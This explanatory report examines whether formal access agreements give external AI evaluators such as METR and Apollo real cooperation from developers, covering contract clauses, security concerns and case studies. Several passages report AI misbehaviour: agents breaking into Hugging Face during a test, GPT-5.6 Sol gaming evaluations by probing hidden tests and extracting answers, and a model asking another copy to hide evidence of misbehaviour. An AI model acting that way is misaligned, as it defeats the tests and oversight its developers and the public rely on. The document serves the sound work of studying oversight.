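# Do Formal Access Agreements Secure Cooperation for External AI Evaluators and Auditors?

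## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and by what right

Companies that build large AI models do most of their own testing for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or assesses its safety practices. It might examine whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether the company's monitoring would catch a model that worked against its instructions. For this the evaluator needs things that only the developer has, such as unreleased models, internal records and employees' time. An access agreement sets out in writing what the evaluator may see, do and publish.

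In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after METR had pointed out gaps. OpenAI also kept the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. Can outside evaluators count on extra time and records like these because a developer has signed an access agreement, or did these researchers get them because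 people at OpenAI chose to help that August?

### The evaluators

A handful of organisations do most of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. It studies what AI systems can do on their own and is funded by donations. Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests models for deceptive behaviour. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, have both begun working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, are government bodies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier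 AI Auditing* that pre-release testing by these two bodies has found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Evaluators and auditors do different work, though the press tends to call them all auditors. An evaluator in the general sense measures something, such as how good a model is at breaking into computers. An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives an opinion, for example on whether a company had the safeguards it promised in place before it released a model with that level of skill. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing presupposes meaningful standards to audit against. Where none exist, an outsider can still do excellent evaluation but has little basis for an audit opinion.

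Embedded evaluators are external evaluators who work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Six METR employees have been embedded at Anthropic since October 2026. Reuters reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes earlier, shorter stays. A staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weak points, and there was a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood. Embedding describes where evaluators work, so they could do either evaluation or auditing.

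### Three kinds of access

Access limits what an evaluator can find out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies the types of access, and most people in the field now use its terms.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough to test whether the model will write working code to exploit a known software flaw when told to. Even for such tests, the evaluator can't try every input and so may miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

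White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values the network computes as it runs), and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. The evaluator can then investigate whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse. The distinction matters because a learned refusal can be removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

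Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, logs, documents, internal test results, and the staff who know about them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR argued that investigators should be able to search training data to see how often similar incidents had already occurred during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could not determine that by querying the finished model.

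Developers usually object to anything beyond black-box access on the grounds that secrets will leak. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and it is hard to see how it could be true in general, since someone with the code can also run the input and output tests. The worry about leaks is more serious. Part of their answer is what they call de facto white-box access, where the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. This protects the weights but does less to protect training methods and other know-how, which evaluators can remember after they leave.

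### The pilots of 2023 and 2024

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early Claude model before their release. Many people thought this meant that an independent body now had oversight of the leading companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement METR published in 2024, corrected this impression, explaining that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations and should not be considered audits. METR ran them under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one formally expected the results to inform a decision about deployment.

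The testers' access was also limited. In its system card for GPT-4 (the document that a developer publishes about a model's behaviour and risks), OpenAI acknowledged that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that it launched. The launched version could handle longer inputs and in some cases solved problems better than the versions they had tried. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement of the launched model's riskiest abilities would have required both fine-tuning and access to that version.

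METR wrote on its website that it wanted "formal arrangements and access commitments" for third-party evaluators, and that it did not yet have any. In 2024, some AI safety researchers complained that the companies were barely using external evaluators, and that METR in particular seemed to have had no special access before a release since the first half of 2023. METR's staff acknowledged that they were too few to evaluate every leading model at short notice, but they thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was the greater constraint.

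The situation has changed considerably since then. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a risk assessment that, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier external evaluations. By October, METR had its team inside Anthropic.

### Four bases of access

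An outside evaluator's access can rest on a public pledge, a memorandum with a government body, a private contract or a statutory duty. These arrangements differ most in who can act when a developer stops cooperating.

A public pledge is the easiest commitment to make. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump under which each developer should have an independent external auditor assess its internal controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it also contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The missing standards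 may be the bigger problem, because an audit checks a company against a standard. Enforcement depends on journalists, customers, employees and politicians embarrassing companies that break the pledge. A consumer-protection agency might treat a plainly false promise as deception, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague one.

Memorandums with government bodies are more specific. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one that gave the US AI Safety Institute a framework for access to new models before and after public release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Such documents normally record intentions and create no duty that a court would enforce. If the company changes its mind, the agency can protest or be less accommodating in future dealings. Access was also voluntary in Britain, where Anthropic declined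 in September 2026 to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, and the decision concerned officials, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

A private contract is binding, but only the parties can sue over a breach, and hardly anyone else would know of one. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators also have reasons to avoid a quarrel. METR acknowledges in its report on the Hugging Face incident that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". An evaluator that sued one developer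 over late data might win, but then find that no other developer wanted to sign with it.

Contracts also impose obligations on the evaluator. Binding agreements cover the METR team at Anthropic, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The arrangement began as a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who promised embedded evaluators on 12 September. They were in place about five weeks later.

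If a statute requires companies to give evaluators access, a regulator or court can act against a company that refuses, whether or not it has signed an agreement. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* noted at the end of 2024 that the United States had no binding rules requiring companies to perform evaluations or submit to them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets an expectation of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not make clear what that means in practice. More general legal powers can also matter, and they can apply to evaluators as well as developers. If the opinion newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* is right, the US Federal Trade Commission was planning in September 2026 to issue compulsory demands for information to OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

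### What cooperation consists of

Formal access is the access granted in the written terms, and cooperation is what the developer's staff do to make that access useful. Cooperation has five parts, which are worth testing separately because an engagement can go well on one and badly on another.

The first test is whether the evaluator received all the records that bear on its question and, if not, whether it knows roughly how many are missing. Everything else depends on this evidence. Gaps are hard to detect because the records an evaluator receives may not show that others exist. METR reported that even the fuller datasets from its last visit to OpenAI missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

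Timeliness is easier to measure. We can count the days from when the evaluator receives the final model or the full data to the launch or publication that the findings should inform. For GPT-4, the evaluator never received the final model. More time also lets evaluators catch their own mistakes. METR's researchers first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a joint project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after the two days first planned, they might well have published the error.

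Access to employees also matters, because logs show what happened but often only an employee can explain why the company had set things up that way. The tests of this access are whether evaluators can choose whom to speak to and whether they can do so without a manager in the room. In October 2026 METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews, Reuters reports. Anthropic has told its employees that, outside the excluded categories, they may share information with the embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

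Practical help is probably the easiest part of cooperation to withhold without anyone noticing. It includes accounts that work, someone to call when they stop working, and enough computing capacity to run the tests. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators unusually high limits on how fast they could query its models, along with free credits for using them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of these credits, though it took no payment for the work. The team had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to help read them, so with an ordinary account it would have learned far less from the same formal access.

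The last part is freedom to publish, meaning how much the evaluator can tell the public without the developer's permission. In the 2023 pilots, METR had no right to tell the public anything. Infobae reports that under the current terms Anthropic cannot veto the embedded team's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. SecureBio, on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, still needs approval before it publishes. Outsiders' knowledge of the other four parts depends on this one, because they cannot tell a bad engagement from a good one if the evaluator may not reveal that the data came late or that nobody would answer its questions.

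## What the agreements put in writing

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, which determine what they can see and whether they need permission to publish. METR can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, but some other evaluators cannot.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On the first tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants, and can publish only if Anthropic approves. SecureBio, which is on this tier, has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next one, from August. Evaluators on the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. CNA and Clubic don't name anyone on that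 tier. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator there so far.

Clubic reports that new partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. This is sensible security practice, but it also lets Anthropic decide who gets more access, so an evaluator that wants more has a reason to soften the criticism in its first review.

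The terms give METR's six embedded staff the same access as an internal risk team, except for a few categories. One of these is model architecture, which Anthropic worries could leak because the same evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, however, Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question really requires them.

METR can learn things that it may not publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, lawyer-client communications and architectural details as categories that Anthropic can have redacted. If METR disputes a redaction in public, it can describe the kind of information removed but not reveal it, so readers can't tell who is right.

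Narrow categories can still cover much of the evidence. METR staff began a study at Anthropic on 12 August, two months before the announcement, of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR published the study on 5 November and reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The study may have run under older terms, but it drew on internal figures for training compute and headcount. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, and a study of how fast a company is improving its models can hardly avoid using such information.

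### OpenAI's promise and its terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that the company would also embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of the pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

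Each organisation has a different assignment. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

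Apollo's assignment is to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had similarly defined outside assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety measures or add evidence for them. Checking a specific claim makes a clear verdict possible, but an evaluator working from a list of claims is less likely to find a problem that nobody at the company has made a claim about.

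The largest difference between the two companies' terms may be in how they are drafted. Anthropic gives METR what an internal team gets and lists the exceptions. OpenAI lists what each evaluator will receive, and describes this as "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. If an agreement lists exceptions, the company has to find a reason to withhold a document, whereas an evaluator working from a list of inclusions has to know that the document exists and then persuade someone that it falls within the agreed scope. Two agreements that cover the same files on paper could therefore work very differently.

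### The clauses and their weak words

Access agreements have to settle much the same matters whoever signs them. Vague wording on any of them lets a developer refuse something later without breaking the agreement.

The scope clause sets the question and the period under study. Developers want to protect their employees' time and keep outsiders away from unrelated secrets, while evaluators need room to follow what they find. According to METR's report, its early 2026 pilot covered the agents that four companies were using internally. At OpenAI, METR will study only the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring,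 is "pending mutual agreement" on its scope. Until the two agree, OpenAI can reject any version of that assessment without breaking its commitment.

The agreement should also name the exact versions of the models. An unreleased model's abilities are a commercial secret for the developer, but the evaluator needs the version that will be released, and often a second version without refusals or filters. OpenAI promises Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). If OpenAI chooses them, Apollo could miss the checkpoint at which a bad tendency was strongest.

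The word "relevant" creates the same difficulty for data and documents. OpenAI will give Apollo relevant training data, and it has good reason to withhold other data that would teach rivals a lot. But evaluators often can't tell which records matter before seeing them, and the employee compiling the files may not know either. A contract could require an index of the records, with sensitive contents left out, so that the evaluator could challenge a particular omission.

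A company can fairly worry that an outsider who interviews its staff will publish an employee's guess as established fact. OpenAI addresses this through attestation, which means Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects readers from error, but Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what an employee said to get it confirmed, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the person. Employees have particular reason to be cautious because, as thezvi recounts, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration.

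METR proposed a different arrangement on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked for private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, CNA reports. Anthropic's terms at least partly meet the request for openness, since METR can dispute redactions in public. Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to the METR team, which makes conversation easier but doesn't guarantee privacy. METR held about fifteen interviews during its eleven weeks of work on the acceleration study, according to Bot Mutiny, so employees were at least available. But the number of interviews doesn't show whether anyone had something unwelcome to report, which is when a right to speak without a manager present matters most.

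Duration clauses protect the developer's release schedule and limit how long its staff must support the work. Evaluators need time to build tests, find mistakes in them and run them again. They may also need access to a model after a newer one replaces it, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a withdrawn model. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to run a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models, which is arguably the more important subject, but the stated intent does not oblige OpenAI to provide any of it.

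Confidentiality terms control what evaluators may repeat, including to their own colleagues. Much depends on whether "confidential" has a definition. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A ban on redacting for bad motives is hard to enforce, because an embarrassing figure can also be a genuine trade secret. Anthropic's approach of fixing categories in advance gives the two sides something firmer to argue about. Transluce's terms are tighter still on one point, as it can't share results about internal-only models with the public. (The bargaining that led to these publication terms is a story of its own.)

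Payment and conflicts of interest are usually easier to disclose than to remove. A developer wants to avoid hiring an evaluator with ties to a rival, and an evaluator needs income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer it evaluates. OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and promises that payment never depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures. That promise rules out paying for a favourable result, but an assessor may still want to be hired again. METR refuses even donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. But developers give it free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it still has a reason to keep their goodwill.

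It is unclear how independent these evaluators are. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of their work, and METR's embedded staff use its offices and laptops. According to Clubic, Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. If so, the work may still be good, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to judge OpenAI.

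Last, an agreement needs terms for ending it. A developer must be able to cut off an evaluator that has leaked secrets or been hacked. The evaluator needs notice, permission to finish writing up what it has already learned, and the right to tell the public that the work stopped early. Without that right, the developer can leave the assessment without anyone outside hearing of it, which is known as a silent exit. A clause that allows termination over "security concerns" without defining them could have much the same effect if it also bars the evaluator from speaking publicly. Termination terms may be the most important part of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which Anthropic entered voluntarily, but CNA and Clubic don't report who can end it or on what notice.

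### Giving "appropriate access" a meaning

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice calls for. They separate three things that a contract can specify independently.

Model access ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, such as activations or log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word. Log-probabilities are useful for assessing rare answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will miss it with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to give that answer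 without waiting for it to appear, but still needs to know which answer to look for.

Model information covers what the developer tells the evaluator about training data, safeguards, the planned release and the results of its own tests. The evaluation timeframe is the time allowed for the work, which Charnock and colleagues found varied from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. They grouped the kinds of access into three levels, which they believe match three standards that the code uses to explain "appropriate".

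| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

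With these categories, a contract could replace "appropriate access to the model" with terms that both sides can check. For example, the developer could promise access to the final version and a version without refusals, including log-probabilities and activations, and to its own test results, for 20 working days before release. If the developer provided the model only eight days before release, both sides would know that it had not met the term. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access" and would also benefit from using these categories.

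One drawback of matching the code is that the lowest of the three levels is called "best practice", because it reflects what companies commonly do. A developer could offer little more than the ability to query the model and still claim to follow best practice. Charnock and colleagues expect that the standards may change over time, but if the definition follows common practice, the standard will stay low as long as companies all give little access. The suggested uses are also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide whether a new model is a minor update or a step-change before choosing the level of access, and at that point usually only the developer has tested it. A developer that underestimates its model would therefore give evaluators the level of access least likely to correct the mistake.

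The taxonomy is for tests of dangerous capabilities, and it has no separate scale for access to staff or to records of how the company is run. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine a model thoroughly and still have no right to ask an engineer why the company had ignored a warning. A contract would need additional terms to cover the questions METR is studying at Anthropic.

### The security case for narrow terms

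Developers have grounds for caution. Evaluators may hold unreleased models and secret documents from several competing companies, which makes them attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May it noticed attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. METR concluded after investigating that neither attack had exposed sensitive information. In August OpenAI (2026) also reported that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the evaluator has to be able to contain the model as well as keep it secret.

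Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to make the argument about security more exact in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. The framework's central tool is a matrix of six types of access and seven categories of risk. Access ranges from querying a model to reaching its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure of secrets, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work has ended. The framework rates the severity of each pairing, then proposes protective measures and assigns them to the developer, the evaluator or both.

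The ratings are indicative expert judgements from a project that Google supported, so they might lean towards caution. Even so, the approach could help evaluators more than it hurts them. A developer that uses it has to say which risk a request creates and how serious it is, and the evaluator can then propose a measure aimed at that risk. For example, if the developer worries that access will outlast the engagement, accounts can be set to expire automatically, which makes that worry a much weaker reason to refuse access altogether.

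Other industries already use many of these measures. Charnock and colleagues describe rooms on company premises where outsiders read documents, staff who escort visitors, and logs of every file opened. Some tools protect both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not have prepared the model for them. These measures take staff time, a common reason for giving less access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use common standards to reduce negotiation.

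Evaluators' own rules have to be the main protection for information they remember or infer, since even log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and architecture. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by codename. METR separates its Anthropic team from its other researchers for a similar reason. This makes the research harder, because a colleague who has seen the same problem at another company can't easily point it out.

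Staged access, such as Anthropic's tiers, eases some of the remaining worry by giving an evaluator little access at first and more as it earns trust. Stages can also apply within a single project, with the evaluator seeing summaries before it asks for the underlying records. This fits the security principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as giving people only the information they need and only for as long as they need it. But investigators often discover what information they need partway through, as METR did when it studied the Hugging Face break-in. A staged agreement therefore needs a procedure for requesting more access, with a named decision-maker, a deadline for the answer, and permission for the evaluator to report a refusal.

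## How access shrinks between the agreement and the evaluation

A developer can keep to every term of an access agreement and still leave the evaluator unable to do its work. Suppose a contract promises ten working days with a new model before release, through an API (the connection that lets outside software send requests to the model). The evaluator plans 600 long runs, and the rate limit, which caps requests over a given time, allows 60 runs a day, so the plan needs all ten days. If the login details arrive two days late and the service is down for another day, the evaluator loses 180 runs, which hardly anyone would go to court over. It loses more if it finds a mistake in its tests in the second week and has to start again.

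### Late models, changed versions and busy staff

Evaluators work last, so delays tend to reduce their time. If training overruns and the launch date stays fixed, the testing period is the easiest thing to shorten. Outsiders can rarely see this happen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The report on OpenAI's GPT-4o is from 7 August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch, while the report on GPT-5 came out on launch day a year later. These dates don't establish that access improved, because they don't show when the developer supplied each model, and a shortage of staff at METR could also explain a late report.

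A model can also change while an evaluator is working on it, as GPT-4 did, and so can a document. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It worked from a text dated 11 February, then received a revised one on 3 March. When METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, the public version of Anthropic's report did not yet include the revisions. METR published a review of each text, explained how the two reviews differed, and promised an update if the final public version changed its opinion. An evaluator can do this only if it knows that a newer version exists.

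Missing background is harder to spot. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material, and METR also used information from a previous review, which a newcomer with an identical contract would not have had. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such a finding can mean that the argument is weak or that the company did not share the supporting evidence. Readers need to know which, because more access could help only in the second case.

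Access to staff is the least dependable part of the arrangement. An agreement can name a contact, but that person may not know the answer, and the engineer who does is busiest just before a launch, when the evaluator has the most questions. If the contact moves to another team, the replacement must work out which requests are still open and what the predecessor agreed to in conversation. Each unanswered message does little harm on its own, so these losses seldom appear in published reports.

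### Britain's wait for early access

Governments had the same problem. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading AI companies had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory that had given the UK's AI Safety Institute any pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but hard to put into practice. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to repeat the testing in every country.

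Both complaints had some merit, since nobody had settled what "access" meant or who would do the testing. But the practical difficulties can't have been very serious, because in June 2024, about two months after that report, Anthropic said it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing, and the difference was a matter of weeks. Google released the model publicly on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". In August, about sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Time magazine reported that the UK institute had received the model only after the March release. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked the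 model.

Google's reply doesn't contradict Time's report, because the institute could have tested the model after its public release. The Seoul text allows this. Under it, companies commit to assess risks before they deploy a model, but they should consider results from outside evaluators and governments only "as appropriate". A developer can also argue that an experimental release isn't yet a deployment, though that label does little to reduce the risk of misuse. Early access in Britain still depends on the company's consent, as the case of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

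### GPT-5.6 Sol: good access, no reliable number

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 suggests that access isn't always what goes wrong. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its own software for running the model on coding tasks, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's safety claims. The testers of GPT-4 didn't have comparable access. METR doesn't report how many days it had for the evaluation.

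METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's standard setup, Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested. In some cases it hid code in a trial submission to find out what was in a secret set of tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

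| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row is nearly useless. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Another week with the same model would probably not have helped much, because METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, or longer ones for which a very high score would still be meaningful. The problem also seems to go beyond one model, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant abilities of public models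 as "getting harder to measure".

METR still reached a judgement. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but METR's own test could not confirm it, and part of the evidence came from the company it was evaluating.

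OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because a company that finds and reports such incidents might also catch worse ones. But it worried that if later models appeared to behave better, it would be hard to tell whether they really were better or training had taught them to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because it would take deep access to the company's internal systems. The access to Sol was therefore much too narrow to test whether OpenAI's monitoring could be trusted, although it was generous for testing what the model could do.

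### Claude Opus 5.5: ten working days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and METR published a summary of its evaluation the same day. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and had API access for ten business days, roughly the middle of the range that Charnock and colleagues found. METR ran five tasks, including a budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of how well Opus 5.5 reasons about conceptual arguments.

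In what it called a preliminary evaluation, METR (2026) set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues what its developers intend.

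These limits matter because of how Anthropic used the result. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". This presumably refers to METR's work, since the system card includes METR's summary. The statement can be accurate and still mislead a hurried reader, who will take "consistent with" to mean that outsiders had checked the company's determination. METR had expressly not tried to do that, and testing limited to five tasks and ten days could produce findings consistent with a speed-up of 1.5 times, and perhaps with a doubling as well.

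### Eleven weeks of company data

While that short evaluation was under way, METR was studying in much more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this study was separate from the embedded scheme, whose employee-level terms Anthropic announced in October, and had begun well before it. The study's publication terms also differed from the scheme's. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information, not just fixed categories of it.

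Even so, this is the best public account of what extensive access looks like day to day. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code changes, and internal analyses of the questions METR was asking. It also gave a great deal of staff time. The two employees who worked most closely with METR met with it frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believed they knew more about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D than anyone else at the company.

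The shortfalls were fairly small, and METR knew about them. The interviews had a wide scope, fixed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic declined to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive. It is more worrying that METR's view of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power that might stop the acceleration, changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months but said it was not confident in this, and further detail might have changed its view again.

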